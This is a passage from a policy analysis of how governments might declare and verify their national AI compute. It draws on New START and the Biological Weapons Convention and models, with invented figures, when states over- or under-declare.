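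The governments could also do this without a third party. Each would first publish a cryptographic hash of its declaration, a short code that anyone can compute from the document but that can't be turned back into it. Both would then release the documents, and any change made after the codes were published would produce a different code. Each document would have to contain a long random number, because otherwise a rival could compute the codes for every plausible total and see which one matched. With a separate code for each site, a government could keep its list secret and reveal only the entries for sites that inspectors chose to visit. A government could still lie in a sealed declaration, but it couldn't choose its false figure in response to its rival's.

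A baseline date in the past removes the reason to buy hardware just before a count, but it puts fast-growing states at a disadvantage. If a state's compute grew by 46 per cent over the past year, a freeze at last year's level would cut its present compute by 32 per cent. China's official total grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, so the same rule would cut it by 59 per cent, which Beijing would probably not accept. Inspectors also can't see data centres as they were a year ago, so they would have to rely on invoices, delivery records and old satellite images, and a state could claim that recently delivered chips had arrived before the baseline date.

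### What others may do with the number

A government that controls chip exports could promise not to use declared data to enforce its controls. This would weaken an import-dependent state's main reason to under-declare. If the state in the example thought the promise had a two-thirds chance of holding, its expected loss for each unit the supplier believed it had would fall from 3 to 1. This loss would equal the gain of 1 from investors, so the state would declare truthfully. If it trusted the promise completely, only the investors would matter and it would publicly declare 22. A promise meant to stop under-declaration could therefore cause over-declaration, unless the figures stayed confidential.

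The government that controls chip exports has several reasons to refuse immunity for declared chips. If a declaration showed 30,000 chips that the government had never licensed, its officials would know about a leak they had promised not to pursue. They could look for separate evidence, but any smuggler they caught would argue that the tip came from the declaration. Buyers might also rush restricted chips into the declaring country before the count, expecting declared chips to be safe.

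Export controls may also help verification. Scher and Thiergart argue that controls concentrate AI compute in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. A government that relaxed enforcement to get honest figures might end up with more countries to monitor.

The promise would also be hard to believe. The American rule that capped chip purchases by most countries lasted four months before a new administration rescinded it, and a promise about enforcement could end as quickly. A narrower promise might be easier to make and keep. It could cover only chips that arrived before a fixed date and leave the government free to act on evidence from sellers and customs records.

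Letting states correct their declarations without penalty would mostly help with honest error. If officials expect punishment for any mistake, an official who discovers that two agencies counted the same data centre has a reason to keep quiet. But a government could abuse the rule by declaring a false figure and correcting it when inspectors are about to arrive. If this let it escape half the penalties it would otherwise face, its misreport would double in the model. The right to correct should therefore end when inspectors announce a visit, and each correction should include an explanation.

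### How others check

Chip sellers could file their own declarations, listing how many chips of each model they delivered to each country. If sellers reported delivering a million chips to a country and its government declared 850,000, the government would have to show that the other 150,000 were broken, resold or in storage. Comparing the two sets of declarations would make it riskier for a government to understate or inflate its count of imported chips. It would be much less effective for domestic chips, because the seller and the buyer answer to the same government and could agree on a false number.

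Sellers' records show smuggled chips as deliveries to another country, so the comparison works best if many countries take part. A shortage in one country's declaration could then explain a surplus in another's. Part of the burden would fall on the sellers, who would have to reveal who their customers are and how much they buy.

Inspectors at a declared site can check a random sample of the listed serial numbers instead of counting every chip. If 1 per cent of the listed chips aren't there, a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing. The chance is nearly the same for a site with a million chips as for one with 10,000.

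Visits to declared sites do little to reveal hidden ones. Baker found that early nuclear inspections, meant to check that civilian material didn't go into weapons, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Under the newer agreements, inspectors can investigate suspect sites much more readily, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker knows of no major failure since, although a programme that stayed hidden wouldn't be known.

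A right to request visits to undeclared sites would make it riskier for a state to leave a site out of its declaration, but it could also let a rival into military bases that have nothing to do with AI. Governments might accept a few requests a year, with short notice and permission to cover sensitive equipment. Requests also carry a risk for the country making them, because naming a building may reveal what its spies or satellites have seen.

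### New START

New START shows how itemised declarations and inspections can support each other. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Both had to report their weapons within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and update the data every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before new solid-fuelled missiles left its factory at Votkinsk.

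Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the hosts at a missile base declared the number of warheads on every missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but had to leave the number visible. They didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, so they couldn't make just one match the declaration. If a fifth of the missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten such inspections would have had an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one.

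Both countries used all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent over 25,000 notifications, nearly six a day. With so many routine updates, a country could change a figure without seeming to admit that the earlier one was false.

Inspections didn't settle every dispute about what counted. Russia complained that it couldn't verify whether launchers the United States had converted to other uses would stay out of nuclear service. The United States replied that it had followed the agreed procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* points out that the treaty didn't require conversions to be irreversible.

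The pandemic stopped New START inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Two and a half years later, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. That figure may well have been accurate, since a state has little reason to leave permitted weapons unused, but a state slightly over the limit would have declared much the same.

Russia stopped sending data in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. The State Department was still highly confident that Russia didn't greatly exceed the limits in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. American intelligence could apparently rule out large violations by itself. Declarations and inspections had helped to rule out small ones, though the department conceded that restoring them wouldn't have removed all the uncertainty.

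### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Britain's draft included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual reports, which now cover laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work.

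The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, but the most confidence-building reports they have filed in a year is 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Some governments may lack the staff to collect the information, so a missing report is weak evidence of a weapons programme. The public can read a report only if the country that filed it agrees, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*.

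Even if every member of the Biological Weapons Convention filed its annual report, the reports couldn't show whether members were obeying the ban. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes broad agreement that they contain too little detail for that. Asking for more detail might make the reports more useful but reduce the number of countries that file. Filing does require a government to find out what its own laboratories are doing, which is useful even if no one else believes the report. A first compute declaration might have the same effect in the United States.

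The Soviet Union hid a large weapons programme from the other members. According to Leitenberg, it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to produce weapons if war with the United States seemed likely, and together they could have started making thousands of tons within a year of an order. Whatever else Moscow put in its annual reports, it left out the purpose of these facilities, because Mikhail Gorbachev was still denying in the early 1990s that the programme existed.

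A defector, the director of one of the main laboratories, revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme to Britain in October 1989. Soviet officials then decided to keep concealing it, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 without success. The two governments Moscow most wanted to deceive already knew about the programme, but they didn't impose a penalty large enough to make Moscow admit to it.

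The admission came in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had pressed Boris Yeltsin. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said that banned activities had continued "from 1946 until March 1992", according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) records that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

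In September 1992 Russia also promised to allow access to its military laboratories, but negotiations over visits failed in 1996. Many civilian facilities opened because the United States and the European Union ran programmes to help convert them to peaceful work. This suggests that rewarding openness can succeed where accusations fail, although Russia may have had more to hide at the military laboratories.

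Members still disagree about what to report. Russia has proposed adding military biomedical work that a country does on another's territory, which raises the same problem as compute rented abroad. A working group on strengthening the convention ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

### Where compute falls

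Inspections can't explain the whole difference between the two agreements, because missiles are much easier to inspect than biology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones for 24 military technologies, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and they may learn secrets about many other things when the technology is widely used in both military and civilian life.

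| Technology | Military and civilian uses look different | Widely used | Typical agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since the early 1970s | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear materials | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Naval vessels | Yes | Yes | Limits, with checks by national intelligence |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban without verification |

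In the 1960s, military missiles looked like the rockets that launched satellites, and the United States demanded inspections that the Soviet Union refused. Once the missiles were in underground silos, American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and the United States dropped its demand. Space technology, however, became harder to classify as military or civilian. By the 1980s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and American officials wouldn't let Soviet inspectors examine systems that so much else depended on.

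Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone," the worst combination of two problems. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, so inspectors would need to see their inner workings. Governments would fear that this access would reveal secrets about everything else that used the same technology.

This argument is strong for AI models and for how people use chips, but weaker for how many chips a country has. A compute declaration only has to separate AI chips from other processors, which a visitor can do from the model number, and doesn't have to separate military chips from civilian ones. Compute is still widely used in civilian life, and one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army. But when a declaration only counts chips, compute is closer to naval vessels than to biotechnology.

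States have managed such technologies by restricting where inspectors go. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors verified the numbers of certain weapons only at designated ports of entry. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips leaving factories or arriving at ports, and see much less of the data centres. This would reveal little about how anyone used the chips. However, smugglers avoid official ports, and the method can't measure how many chips a country already has.

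AI work could also shift to general-purpose processors. LineShine's already include circuits for AI arithmetic. If ordinary processors become good enough at AI work, a fixed chip list will either leave them out and miss a lot of compute, or include them and cover most of the computers in the country.

### One state under four rules

The example state has 2 million H100e, or 20 units. It gains 2 for each extra unit that people at home believe it has, and loses 1 for each extra unit that a foreign chip supplier believes it has. The penalty setting, k, is 1. These values and the others in the table are invented, and the predictions come from the toy model.

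| Form | m | p | Likely declaration, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public total | +2 − 1 = +1 | 0.2 | 2.25 |
| Confidential range | −1 | 0.2 | 1 to 3, which is accurate |
| Itemised exchange with visits | −2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Baseline for a coming limit | +4 − 1 = +3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

If the total is public, the state over-declares because it cares more about its audience at home than about the supplier. It would probably count unfinished data centres, which is easier to defend than claiming chips that don't exist.

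Only the supplier's government sees the confidential range, so the state would like to look smaller. The next range down is 0 to 1 million, and claiming it would lower the supplier's estimate by 15 units. That is worth 15 to the state, but the expected penalty is at least 20, so the state tells the truth. If the boundary between the two ranges were at 1.9 million instead of 1 million, the state would almost certainly claim the lower range.

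In the itemised exchange, declaring a unit harms the state twice as much, because the supplier can see from the list which models the state has. The state leaves out about 200,000 H100e, most likely whole sites with restricted chips, and gives accurate figures for the rest. A believable promise not to use the list for export controls would remove this motive for leaving chips out.

The baseline produces the largest over-declaration because each declared unit also adds to what the state may keep, a benefit set at 4 in the table. As with any limit based on existing stocks, the state would under-declare instead once it wanted to exceed its allowance.

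Most of these predictions depend on how much the state needs foreign chips. If the supplier's reaction lowered the state's payoff by 3 per unit instead of 1, the state would publicly declare 1.75 million rather than 2.25 million. It would also falsely claim the lowest confidential range, because the gain would rise to 45 while the penalty stayed near 20. If the burden of an itemised list tripled as well, its list would shrink to 1.4 million. Only the baseline would still be too high, at 2.1 million.

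A government may also face these forms one after another. If the original state published a figure of 2.25 million H100e and later submitted an itemised list of 1.8 million, it would have to explain the difference of 450,000. It could pad the list with chips that inspectors wouldn't find, or correct the public figure. It would be more willing to correct the figure if corrections carried no penalty.
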